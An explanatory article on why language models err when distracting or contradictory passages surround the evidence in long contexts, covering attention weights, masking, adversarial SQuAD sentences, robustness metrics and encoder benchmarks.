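# How language models handle distracting and conflicting passages in long contexts, and what attention has to do with it

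## What distracting passages, conflicting passages and attention are

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict missing or following words. People often use one to answer questions about text they supply, such as search results, a contract or medical notes. This text is called the context. In retrieval-augmented generation, which is now common, a search system adds passages to the context before the model answers. Much of what a search returns doesn't help. It may be about something else, be on topic but lack the answer, or contradict the correct answer. Language models make more mistakes when text like this surrounds the passage that contains the answer, and researchers disagree about why. Most of their explanations involve attention, the operation by which a model combines information from different parts of its input.

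### One question and four contexts

"What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" is a question from SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, in which every question refers to one paragraph of a Wikipedia article. The paragraph here reports that two of Nikola Tesla's uncles raised money in January 1880 to help him leave Gospić for Prague, so the answer is Prague. Consider four contexts for it:

1. The paragraph alone. It contains the evidence, the part of the context from which the correct answer follows. Many papers call this the gold passage.
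2. The paragraph and a few hundred repetitions of "The grass is green. The sky is blue." This is neutral filler, which has no bearing on the question and only makes the context longer.
3. The paragraph and the sentence "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881." This is a hard distractor: it stays close to the subject of the question but does not answer it.
4. The paragraph and the sentence "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880." This is a rival statement, because it gives a different answer to the same question.

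"Distractor" on its own covers any text in the context that does not support the correct answer.

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, print the two Chicago sentences together to show how much changing a name and a digit can change the meaning. Someone who reads the third context can believe all of it and still answer Prague. The fourth forces the reader to choose, but its wording doesn't show which statement is right; the reader would have to know which source is reliable, or which is newer. So anyone who builds a test from conflicting statements has to decide what counts as a correct response. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, collected 5,781 conflicting cases and decided this separately for each type of conflict. They accept a single answer when one passage is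 misinformation, but want a summary that covers every side when the passages express different political views or concern different people with the same name. GPT-5, the most accurate of their seven models on the misinformation cases, got 61.5% of them right.

The difference between hard distractors and rival statements is less clear in practice than in the Tesla example. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) take their hard distractors from a keyword search of Wikipedia and use another language model to remove every passage that contains the correct answer. This filter does not remove passages that give a wrong answer, so some of the distractors may be rival statements.

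### Conflict with memory and conflict within the context

A context can also contradict what the model learned in training. If we change "Prague" to "Vienna" in the Tesla paragraph and add nothing else, the context contains only the answer Vienna, and the opposing answer exists only in the model's memory. This is a context–memory conflict. The fourth context above is a conflict within the context, since it contains both answers. The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these two from conflicts inside the model's memory, where the same model gives different answers to differently worded versions of a question. It describes context–memory conflict as the most studied of the three.

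Whether a text produces a context–memory conflict depends on what the model has learned. If it never learned where Tesla moved, "Vienna" does not contradict its memory. For this reason, Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*, first ask each question without context. The questions a model answers correctly are its known knowledge, and the rest are its unknown knowledge. They then mask the answer in the supporting text, have DistilBERT, a small language model, fill the gap with something else, and count the substitute as the correct answer.

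All of this is called "knowledge conflict", so it is easy to cite a finding about memory as if it concerned two contradictory passages, but it is only weak evidence about them. In the Vienna version, the context contains only one answer, so a model that gives more weight to its context gives more weight to that answer and will do better by the rule that Shaier and colleagues use. When the context contains both Prague and Chicago, the extra weight could go to either.

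### How attention divides a fixed total

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a vector, a list of numbers. Nearly all current models are transformers, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced. A transformer consists of a stack of layers, and in each layer every token collects information from other tokens. The layer computes three vectors per token: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. To find out how much token *i* should take from token *j*, it multiplies the query of *i* with the key of *j*, scales the result by the square root of the vectors' length *d*, and passes all such scores through a function called softmax:

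zᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

αᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(zᵢₗ)

The result αᵢⱼ is the attention weight that token *i* gives to token *j*, a number between 0 and 1. The sum in the denominator runs over every token that *i* may use, so the weights add up to 1. Token *i* receives the average of the value vectors, weighted by α. Attention on the evidence is the sum of the weights that fall on the evidence tokens. Gao and colleagues study this sum at the last token before the answer, because the model predicts the next word from that token's position.

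In a made-up example, the evidence is one token with a score of 5, and each of 1,000 filler tokens has a score of −3. Since exp(5) is about 148.4 and exp(−3) is about 0.0498, the filler tokens add about 49.8 to the denominator. The evidence's attention weight is then 148.4 / 198.2, or about 0.75.

| Context | Weight on evidence | Weight on filler | Weight on added token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence alone | 1.00 | – | – |
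| Evidence and 1,000 filler tokens | 0.75 | 0.25 | – |
| The same, and a distractor with score 3 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| The same, and a rival with score 5 (no distractor) | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.43 |

Each filler token gets at most 0.00025 of the attention weight, but together they get a quarter of it, because softmax gives every token some weight unless the designer excludes it. Even so, it would take about 2,980 filler tokens to get as much weight as the one rival.

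The formula contains nothing about truth or contradiction. A hard distractor that happened to score 5 would push the evidence down to 0.43 just as the rival does. The filler, for its part, lowers the evidence and the rival in the same proportion: without any filler the two would stand at 0.50 each, and with it they are still level. So if the model's answer depends on which candidate gets more weight, filler should be harmless here; if it depends on how much weight the evidence has in absolute terms, filler costs something. The arithmetic can't decide between these. (From the same formula Gao and colleagues derive that the first few hard distractors do the most damage.)

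A real model also has many sets of attention weights, because each layer contains several attention heads, parallel units with their own queries, keys and values. The base model that Vaswani and colleagues trained in 2017 had six layers of eight heads in the half that reads the input, so it computed 48 sets of weights for every input token. One head may give the evidence a weight of 0.9 while another in the same layer gives it almost none, so any figure for "the attention on the evidence" depends on which heads are measured. Gao and colleagues chose retrieval heads, for which earlier work had found that more weight on the target passage goes with more correct answers. Even in these heads, a token with a large weight can have little influence, because a small value vector adds little to the head's output and later steps in the layer transform that output.

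*Task Matters* (2025) reports earlier work on context–memory conflict that found some attention heads specialised in the context and others in the model's memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes a later finding, also on context–memory conflict, that such heads can swap roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, which makes a clear division between them doubtful.

### Which tokens can use which

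Designers use a mask to control which tokens can draw on which others. Vaswani and colleagues set the score of each forbidden pair to minus infinity, so its exponential, and therefore its weight, is zero. Their original transformer was an encoder-decoder model for translation. In the encoder, each token can use all the input tokens before and after it. In the decoder, which writes the output, each token can use only itself, the earlier output tokens and the whole encoded input.

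Later models often keep only the encoder or the decoder. An encoder-only model such as BERT scores or labels text instead of generating it. Each token can use the text on both sides, which *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) calls a fully visible mask. A decoder-only model, the type used for most chat models, puts the input and output into one sequence and applies the one-directional, or causal, mask throughout. The 2019 paper also describes a compromise, the prefix mask, which makes the input fully visible and only the output causal. A model's mask can be changed after pre-training. *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025) compares causal and fully visible masks while fine-tuning Gemma, a family of models pre-trained with causal attention, to work as an encoder.

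For the Tesla question, the mask determines which of the two statements can influence the model's representation of the other. If the Prague sentence comes first, a decoder-only model represents it without any information from the Chicago sentence, but its representation of the Chicago sentence can include information from the Prague one. In BERT, each sentence can influence the representation of the other. The final token in a decoder-only model can use information from everything before it, so a causal mask does not prevent the model from using a distractor when it starts its answer.

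### What "broad attention" can mean

Writers who say that one model attends more broadly than another may be referring to reach, spread or context share. Reach is the set of tokens that a token can attend to, which the mask determines. Vaswani and colleagues proposed limiting reach to a neighbourhood for very long inputs, since the computation needed for full attention grows with the square of the input length. Spread is how evenly the attention weights are distributed over the tokens within reach. Context share is how much weight goes to the context as a whole, rather than to the question, the instructions and the rest of the input.

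Reach and context share don't determine how much weight the evidence gets. In the table above, the context share is 1 in every row because all the tokens belong to the context, yet the weight on the evidence falls from 1 to 0.43. Two heads can also have the same reach and context share but spread their weight differently. Suppose each can reach the same 1,002 context tokens and gives 0.9 of its weight to the context. If one puts all of that on the evidence token and the other distributes it evenly, the evidence gets 0.9 from the first and 0.0009 from the second.

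### The misleading sentences of 2017

Jia and Liang gave the first well-known demonstration of the problem. The best system on SQuAD at the time had an F1 score of 84.7%, not far below the human score of 91.2%. F1 measures the word overlap between the given answer and the correct one. Jia and Liang suspected that systems achieved such scores largely by matching words, and tested this by adding text to the end of each paragraph.

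Their main method, AddSent, first alters the question so that a sentence built from it won't answer the original. The program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones, which is how Tesla becomes Tadakatsu. It then picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one and uses about fifty hand-written rules to turn the altered question and fake answer into a statement. Crowdworkers fix the grammar and remove any sentence that contradicts the correct answer. From the remaining sentences, the program picks the one on which the tested model does worst. A second method, AddAny, searches for the ten words that hurt the model most, drawn from common words and the question itself, and produces gibberish.

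AddSent lowered the average F1 of sixteen published models from 75.4% to 36.4%. AddAny, which Jia and Liang ran on four of them, lowered the average to 6.7%. In 96.6% of the errors that AddSent caused in those four, the model copied its answer from the added sentence. Human scores fell much less, from 92.6% to 79.5% with the worst of several added sentences and to 89.2% with a random one. Jia and Liang checked 100 failures by hand and found only one added sentence that contradicted the right answer. AddSent sentences are therefore hard distractors, and the experiment doesn't test how models handle conflicting statements.

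Jia and Liang's paper contains two results that matter for attention. The weakest of the sixteen systems was a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier with no attention mechanism. Its score fell by just over half (from 50.4% to 23.2%), about the same proportion as the average, so word matching is enough to make a system distractible. The most robust systems, two versions of a model called Mnemonic Reader, had an extra layer for relating distant parts of the paragraph to each other. Jia and Liang guessed, but did not test, that this layer helped the model find all the evidence for the correct answer. If they were right, relating distant parts of the paragraph made the model less distractible.

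Training on such sentences helped less than it first appeared to. One retrained model rose from 34.8% to 70.4% on AddSent, but scored only 39.2% when Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the front and changed the fake answers. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, concluded that AddSent training teaches a model to ignore the last sentence and a fixed list of answers. They put the added sentence at random positions and varied the fake answers during training, which raised a stronger model from 42.45% to 76.95% on AddSent. That model did equally well on the altered version.

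### The rival claims

Shaier and colleagues compared six encoders and suggest that paying more attention to everything in its context makes a model both easier to distract and better at following a context that contradicts its memory. The analysis by Gao and colleagues points to a simpler explanation, that only the share of attention left on the evidence matters, whatever kind of text receives the rest. A third possibility is that separate components, perhaps different attention heads, handle distracting and conflicting passages. We could then infer little from a model's resistance to distractors about how it handles contradictions.

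## How robustness to distracting text is measured

Both rival claims are about which models are more easily misled by irrelevant text, so testing them requires measuring how easily a model is misled. Researchers use several measures, and two of them can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders.

### Accuracy lost, accuracy kept and the position gap

Let A₀ be a model's accuracy when the context contains little besides the evidence, and A₁ its accuracy after the experimenter adds distracting text. The absolute accuracy drop D and the retained share R are:

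D = A₀ − A₁

R = A₁ / A₀

The two disagree in an experiment from *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (Dhara and Sheth, 2026). Dhara and Sheth tested gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini on 200 questions from SQuAD and 200 from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions need facts from several passages. The shortest context was a 256-token window containing the answer. They lengthened it by putting pieces of other questions' contexts in front, leaving out any that contained the answer.

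| Model and dataset | Accuracy at 256 tokens | Accuracy at 2,048 tokens | D | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1, HotpotQA | 0.575 | 0.305 | 0.270 | 0.53 |
| gpt-4.1-mini, HotpotQA | 0.505 | 0.260 | 0.245 | 0.51 |
| gpt-4.1, SQuAD | 0.635 | 0.570 | 0.065 | 0.90 |
| gpt-4.1-mini, SQuAD | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.025 | 0.95 |

On HotpotQA, the larger model lost more points of accuracy but kept a slightly larger share of its original accuracy. Dhara and Sheth write that the smaller model dropped more, which their figures contradict. The two drops differ by only five questions, so this result is no reason to prefer either model. D and R can disagree in other comparisons too. A model that starts at 10% can't lose more than 10 points, so D makes weak models look more robust than they are. R becomes erratic when A₀ is small, because a handful of questions can halve it. A₀ also includes questions that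 the model could answer from memory, which Shaier and colleagues separate out as known knowledge.

Dhara and Sheth explain the losses with a simple model in which attention on the evidence is proportional to the evidence's share of the tokens. Attention on the evidence would then fall to an eighth as the context grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens. They suggest that the chance of a correct answer falls in proportion to this attention, or to a higher power of it when a question needs several pieces of evidence. This fits the larger losses on HotpotQA. But under this model, accuracy on questions that need one piece would also fall to an eighth, and on SQuAD the models kept 90% and 95% of theirs. Dhara and Sheth call the formula a crude approximation and did not measure attention. If attention on the evidence does determine the answer, either it falls much more slowly than the evidence's share of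 the tokens, or accuracy doesn't fall in proportion to it.

To find the position gap, the experimenter keeps all the text the same, moves the evidence to different positions *p*, and compares the best accuracy with the worst:

G = max A(p) − min A(p)

An average over positions hides this gap. A model that scores 80% with the evidence first and 66% with it last has the same average as one that scores 73% in both places. Dhara and Sheth always put the evidence at the end, so they can't measure the gap. G is never negative, so chance alone makes it positive. This upward bias is larger when the experimenter tries many positions with few questions.

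### How distracting a single passage is

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, score individual passages instead of whole tests. They start with a question *q* and a passage *p* that doesn't contain its answer. Their prompt tells the model to answer only from the supplied documents, and to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the answer isn't there. They then add "NO-RESPONSE" to the prompt as the answer, run the model over the whole text once, and look up the probability it gave to the first token of that answer. The distracting effect is what remains:

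DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

If the model gives "NO-RESPONSE" a probability of 0.97, the passage scores 0.03. A score near 1 means the model would almost certainly attempt an answer. The model generates no text, so the method takes little compute but doesn't show what the model would have answered, or whether the answer would have come from the passage or from memory. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the score to rank passages for the same question, since a tendency to answer from memory should affect all their scores about equally.

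They took questions from Natural Questions and three other datasets. An ordinary search represents questions and Wikipedia passages as vectors and returns the passages closest to the question. A modified search first subtracts the vector of the correct answer from that of the question, which favours passages that are on topic but far from the answer. They ran both searches with and without a reranker, a second model that reorders the top 20 results. They also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write passages of four kinds:

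- a passage on a related topic
- a hypothetical situation in which the answer is different
- a wrong answer that the passage denies
- a wrong answer that the passage presents as uncertain

Amiraz and colleagues removed every passage that contained the correct answer or implied it according to an entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another. Passages with wrong answers pass this filter, as they do in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, and three of the four kinds of written passages are meant to suggest a wrong answer. The score therefore also covers passages that are not hard distractors in the strict sense. With Llama-3.1-8B, the related-topic passages were the least distracting of the four kinds.

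Ordinary search with reranking was a more effective source of distractors than any kind of purpose-written passage. Its highest-ranked irrelevant passage was the most distracting one available, alone or tied, for 52% of the questions. Passages near the top of the results were more distracting than those further down, and reranking made the top ones even more distracting. A better search system may therefore return fewer irrelevant passages but more harmful ones. For the question of when the cartoon *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network, the evidence gives April 2005, while another passage from the search reports that episodes with a different English dub began there on 29 September 2007. This second passage scored 1.0 with all seven models in the study, and Llama-3.2-3B answered with the 2007 date even when it also had the evidence. The second passage is a hard distractor because both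 passages can be true, but it is easy to mistake for one that contradicts the evidence.

The distraction scores of passages were moderately correlated across models. The rank correlation between two models, which is 1 if their scores put the passages in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated, ranged from 0.47 to 0.76. Amiraz and colleagues conclude that how distracting a passage is depends little on the model, which is a stronger claim than these correlations support. Falcon-3-3B accounts for some of the variation, and without it the lowest correlation is 0.58. This model often answers when it should abstain, whatever the passage, so its scores partly measure how well it follows instructions. But scores from other models can also differ widely for the same passage. A text denying that a Willie Nelson song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II* scored 0.04 with Llama-3.3-70B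 and 1.0 with Qwen-2.5-3B.

To test whether the score predicts wrong answers, Amiraz and colleagues combined the evidence with either a weakly distracting passage (score below 0.2) or a strongly distracting one (above 0.8). The table gives percentage accuracy on Natural Questions. D and R compare accuracy with the evidence alone to accuracy with the evidence plus a strongly distracting passage.

| Model | Evidence alone | With weak | With strong | D | R |
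|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 11.1 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 80.1 | 73.9 | 6.7 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5 | 74.1 | 67.1 | 11.4 | 0.85 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1 | 81.5 | 73.3 | 10.8 | 0.87 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9 | 75.5 | 69.4 | 11.5 | 0.86 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 80.4 | 73.7 | 8.7 | 0.89 |

A score measured without the evidence thus predicts how much a passage lowers accuracy when it appears beside the evidence. The table is less useful for comparing models, because the cut-offs apply to each model's own scores, and a passage that strongly distracts one model may hardly affect another. Each accuracy is an average over both orders of the two passages, so the table can't show a position gap. These results are compatible with both rival claims. The study didn't measure attention, and neither claim requires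 two passages of the same length to receive the same amount of attention.

### Answers that change while accuracy stays the same

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. After we add irrelevant text, 8 of those 70 answers become wrong and 8 of the other 30 become right. Accuracy is still 70%, so D is 0 and R is 1, even though 16 answers switched between right and wrong and only 62 of the original 70 correct answers are still correct.

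Counting changed answers isn't enough either, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. Suppose a model always gets 54 of the questions right and 14 wrong, and has an even chance of getting each of the other 32 right. If we ask every question twice with the same prompt, about 16 answers will differ, 8 in each direction on average. If we see a similar number of changes after adding irrelevant text, they might all be due to chance.

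Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, deal with this by asking each question many times. For question *i*, they subtract the share of correct answers without added text from the share with it, which gives a change Δᵢ between −1 and 1. They report two summaries of these changes:

instability = (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ|

worst-tail degradation = −(average Δᵢ over the worst 10% of questions)

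In the example with 8 losses and 8 gains, if the answers don't vary at random, instability is 0.16. Worst-tail degradation is 0.8, because eight of the ten worst questions go from always right to always wrong and the other two don't change. In the example with 32 even chances, the true value of both measures is 0.

Even if the added text had no effect, random variation would make the measured instability positive. Zhang and colleagues estimate the instability expected from chance by drawing both groups of answers from the runs without added text, then subtract it from the measured value. For gpt-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the measured instability was 4.6% and the amount expected from chance was 2.2%, which leaves 2.4%.

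The added text consisted of 10,000 tokens of meaningless pseudo-words in front of the question. Zhang and colleagues made ten such texts and collected two answers with each, plus twenty answers without any. They used up to 500 questions each from MMLU-Pro, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many subjects) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions). Six of the eight models ran without reasoning, the step-by-step working that many current models produce before they answer. The last two in the table can't switch it off, so they ran at their lowest setting. These are the MMLU-Pro results in percent, after the correction for chance:

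| Model | Accuracy without added text | Change in accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| gpt-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| gpt-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
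| gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

Instability is the average size of the change per question, not the share of answers that flipped, although Zhang and colleagues speak of prediction flips. An instability of 5% could mean that one question in twenty flipped completely or that half of them moved by ten points. The changes are concentrated, with the most improved tenth and the most degraded tenth of the questions accounting for 88.3% of the total. Overall accuracy sometimes shifted too, with changes across the four benchmarks ranging from −5.9 points (DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SimpleQA) to +8.5 points (gemini-3.1-flash-lite on GPQA, where instability was also highest, at 13.6%).

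Different models changed their answers on different questions. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between the changes in two models was 0.00. Chance variation can't explain this, because two halves of the same model's runs correlated at 0.73 on average. Amiraz and colleagues found moderate agreement between models, possibly because they used different text. On-topic passages might trigger a weakness that models share, while pseudo-words may affect each model differently. But the two results aren't directly comparable, because Amiraz and colleagues compared passages and this study compared questions.

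The questions also come without an evidence passage, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model loses track of the evidence. One could extend the second rival claim to say that the pseudo-words take attention away from the question itself, but that would explain the losses more easily than the gains.

### Results for current large models

Reasoning makes answers more stable. Both of Zhang and colleagues' measures fell sharply when gpt-5.4 went from no reasoning to low reasoning, although going from medium to high did not reduce worst-tail degradation further. When they asked gpt-4.1 to work step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3% to 1.3%.

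Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, nevertheless report large drops in score for seven reasoning models, all from 2025. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, has 2,766 questions from eleven datasets, which cover answering from retrieved passages, reasoning, alignment and tool use. The models received each question either alone or with random documents, random chat histories, or hard distractors. Hard distractors lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's average score from 77.8 to 48.0, a relative loss of 38.3%. gpt-oss-120b fell less, from 72.0 to 50.2, and so ended with the higher score.

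The paper's most striking figure is an 80.6% loss for a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but much of this loss is due to the type of average used. Lee and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals, so one score near zero makes the whole average low. This model's score on one tool-use dataset fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average of the same eleven scores, its loss is about 45%, and Gemini-2.5-Pro's is 29%. Losses differ even more between individual datasets. Gemini-2.5-Pro fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on MultihopRAG, which requires combining several retrieved passages, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics.

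For some datasets, Lee and colleagues also give credit if at least one of eight attempts succeeds. A model that is right half the time would score 99.6% under this rule, so the score can hide the kind of instability that Zhang and colleagues looked for.

Lee and colleagues say that even random text damages alignment, but the figures they cite come from tests with hard distractors. In those tests, scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, fell from 94.0 to 60.5 for Gemini-2.5-Pro and from 93.0 to 33.7 for DeepSeek-R1. With random documents, the two models scored 90.0 and 87.0.

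They also looked at attention in one model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on simple arithmetic problems with irrelevant numbers added. The model directed far more strong attention to the added text when its answer was wrong than when it was right. This agrees with the second rival claim but doesn't establish it, because the right and wrong answers came from different problems, and a model that has already begun to calculate with the irrelevant numbers will attend to them for that reason. The problems contained no contradictions, so they can't be used to test whether broader attention helps with those.

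More recent models seem to cope better with some long contexts. *GraphNIAH* (2026), a test of reasoning over graphs, varied the context from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. GPT-5.6-Luna stayed between 38% and 44%, and Gemini-3.8-Flash fell from 71% to 60%. Neither change was statistically significant, but the test may have had too few questions to detect an 11-point fall. The type of added text, such as essays, code or Wikipedia articles, made no clear difference. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports less favourable results. GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 did well on several basic tasks at 128,000 tokens, but got much worse as the tasks became harder.

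### What string matching and model judges get wrong

All these figures depend on how the experimenter grades answers. Dhara and Sheth require an exact match with the reference answer after minor clean-up. If a longer context changes only how a model words its correct answers, its measured accuracy drops. Amiraz and colleagues accept any answer that contains the reference. This rule accepts "George Washington" when the reference is "Washington", but it would also accept "not Prague but Chicago" when the reference is "Prague". It can still be too strict, since it would reject "in the 1970s" for one of their questions, where the reference is "during the 1970s".

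In *Inside-Out* (2025), 669 candidate answers for one type of fact matched the reference exactly, and a model judge accepted another 2,887. A hand check of 135 of the judge's additions confirmed 129, so exact matching had found only about a fifth of the correct answers. Word-overlap measures give partial credit, but *ListQA* (2026) describes how they don't count "title game" as equivalent to "championship game" and give credit to an answer with the wrong year if enough other words agree.

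Model judges compare meanings, so they avoid most of these errors, but they make others. In *ReCoQA* (2026), a benchmark about real estate, the judge rejected correct lists because the items were in reverse order, and accepted a list when the question asked for a number. Its average scores were still within 0.3 percentage points of those from exact matching for all four models, so two scoring methods can have similar averages even when they disagree on individual answers.

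Grading also depends on whether the judge is given the reference answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) includes prompts for both versions. A judge without the reference has to rely on what it learned in training, so it would be a poor choice for context–memory conflicts. If the experimenter has changed Prague to Vienna in the Tesla paragraph and counts Vienna as correct, the judge may well mark that answer wrong.

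Many researchers use string matching first and pass only the answers that fail to a judge. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) does this and finds that judging every answer gives similar results. Lee and colleagues also do this, using a rule-based checker followed by Gemini-2.5-Pro. Because the judge sees only answers already marked wrong, it can only raise a score. Distracting text causes more failures, which gives the judge more chances to accept a wrong answer. This would make the measured drop in score too small.

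## Six encoder models tested with noise and with conflicting passages

Shaier and colleagues based their claim about distractible models on two tests of six small encoder-only models. In one, they added meaningless words to the context, and in the other, they replaced the original answer with a different one. Models that did badly in the first test often did well in the second, and the researchers suggested that such models may be "more attentive to everything in the context". The six models date from 2018 to 2020, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the published figures still let us check whether the pattern holds across the data and whether differences in attention could have produced it.

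BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT use full attention, so every token can attend to every other token. Longformer and BigBird are long-context encoders, which can process longer texts because each token attends to only some of the others.

### How Longformer and BigBird save on attention

Full attention takes 64 times as much computation for a text of 4,096 tokens as for one of 512, the usual limit for models like BERT. *Longformer* (Beltagy, Peters and Cohan, 2020) reduces this computation with a sliding window. In its pretrained model, each token can directly use only the 256 tokens on either side of it. Information from further away arrives indirectly, because in the second layer a token draws on neighbours that collected information from their own neighbours in the first. With twelve layers, the range grows in principle to about 6,000 tokens.

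With a window alone, the model can't directly compare a question with a passage 1,000 tokens away. Beltagy and colleagues therefore make a few tokens global, so that they can attend to every token in the text and every token can attend to them. For question answering, these are the question's tokens and sometimes those of the answer options. Global tokens also have their own queries, keys and values. On WikiHop, a set of multiple-choice questions whose answers depend on several documents, Longformer scored 73.8%. It scored 72.2% without the separate queries, keys and values, and 65.5% when the global tokens were also removed.

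Suppose a 3,000-token article has the sentence about Tesla and Prague near the beginning and the one about Chicago near the end. In Longformer, the tokens in these two sentences can't attend to each other directly. The question's tokens can attend to both sentences in one layer, and each sentence's tokens can attend to the question's tokens in the next. Information about the contradiction can still reach each sentence this way, but only after the question's tokens have mixed it with information from the rest of the article.

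*Big Bird* (Zaheer, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2020) keeps the window and the global tokens and adds random links, which shorten the route between distant tokens. One of its two base models divides the text into blocks of 64 tokens. Tokens in each block can attend to their own block, its two neighbours, three blocks picked at random, and the first two blocks, which are global. In an early trial on 512-token inputs, a model with only a window scored 76.4 on SQuAD, one with only random links scored 83.0, and one with both scored 85.1. BERT scored 88.5, and this gap is one reason Zaheer and colleagues added the global tokens.

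They also prove, assuming a widely used conjecture in complexity theory, that such patterns need many more layers than full attention for at least one task. In this task, each of *n* vectors has to find the one least like it. Full attention can do this in a single layer, but a pattern whose number of links grows only about as fast as the length of the text needs nearly *n* layers. Checking every statement in a text against every other is a similar comparison, although the proof is about vectors, not sentences.

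Longformer and BigBird both limit which tokens each token can attend to, so on the same text their attention reaches no further than BERT's. They are called "long-context" models because they accept more text, not because they attend more broadly than the other four.

### What the longer reach is worth

Qin, Feng and Van Durme (2022), in *The NLP Task Effectiveness of Long-Range Transformers*, tested whether such models use distant text. They cut documents into chunks, ran the model on each chunk separately, and compared the results with those from whole documents. If distant text helps, larger chunks should give better scores.

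Qin and colleagues also tested coreference resolution, the task of working out which expressions in a document refer to the same person or thing. Longformer's F1 score rose from 75.7 with 128-token chunks to 77.4 with 512-token chunks, then fell to 76.3 on whole documents. BigBird scored 77.6 both with 512-token chunks and on whole documents. They also grouped pairs of expressions by distance. Longformer did no better on distant pairs when it could read more text at once, and its scores fell more with distance than those of models limited to shorter chunks.

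They got a different result on TriviaQA, where the model has to find answers in documents that average about 2,900 tokens. Without global tokens, Longformer scored 63.9 with 512-token chunks and 63.7 on whole documents. When they made the question's tokens global, it scored 73.0. The gain was largest on long documents, and they think global tokens make the model less distracted by directing more attention to the question. To check this, they measured how strongly the model's error depended on each input token's vector. The question accounted for a larger share of this dependence in models with global tokens. However, this measures influence rather than attention weight, and the experiment included no distractors of known strength, so the link to distraction is still a guess.

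In the coreference task, which has no question, they tried making every token global. With 512-token chunks, this slightly lowered Longformer's score, from 77.4 to 77.2 with one coreference method and from 77.7 to 77.4 with another. Longformer benefited much more from a direct link between the question and the whole document than from just letting tokens attend to more of the text, which did little.

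### Gibberish and replaced answers

Shaier and colleagues used two sets of multiple-choice questions. SciQ has about 13,000 science exam questions, most with a supporting paragraph, and the researchers dropped the rest. MedMCQA has 194,000 medical questions. They fine-tuned each of the six models on the training questions for up to 20 passes, stopping early when validation results no longer improved. They report one score per model and condition, without any spread over repeated runs.

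The noise test uses an adapted version of AddAny, a 2017 method that searches for a string of words that harms a model's answers. The adapted version looks for the words that give the correct option the lowest probability. The search runs separately on each model, so the six models were tested on different text. A low score can mean that a model is easy to distract, or that the search happened to work well on it. The noise is also gibberish, unlike the on-topic passages that a search engine returns.

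For the conflict test, DistilBERT proposed ten replacements for the answer in the supporting text. Shaier and colleagues removed any identical to the original answer. They replaced one of the wrong options with the new answer and left the original answer in the list. The model had to choose the new answer. The filter compares only spelling, so synonyms can remain. If DistilBERT replaced "heat" with "warmth", both options would be right, but a model that chose "heat" would be marked wrong.

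These are the percentage scores on known questions, the ones that the model in question answered correctly without any context:

| Model | SciQ, original | SciQ, noise | SciQ, conflict | MedMCQA, original | MedMCQA, noise | MedMCQA, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 97.4 | 56.5 | 63.1 | 84.1 | 75.7 | 56.5 |
| BigBird | 99.1 | 36.7 | 75.2 | 83.9 | 65.5 | 47.9 |
| Longformer | 99.5 | 71.4 | 66.3 | 84.9 | 61.7 | 53.2 |
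| RoBERTa | 99.5 | 20.0 | 73.4 | 88.3 | 76.6 | 62.1 |
| ALBERT | 99.2 | 55.0 | 69.4 | 76.6 | 41.6 | 39.8 |
| DistilBERT | 97.4 | 4.0 | 73.0 | 84.1 | 63.3 | 62.5 |

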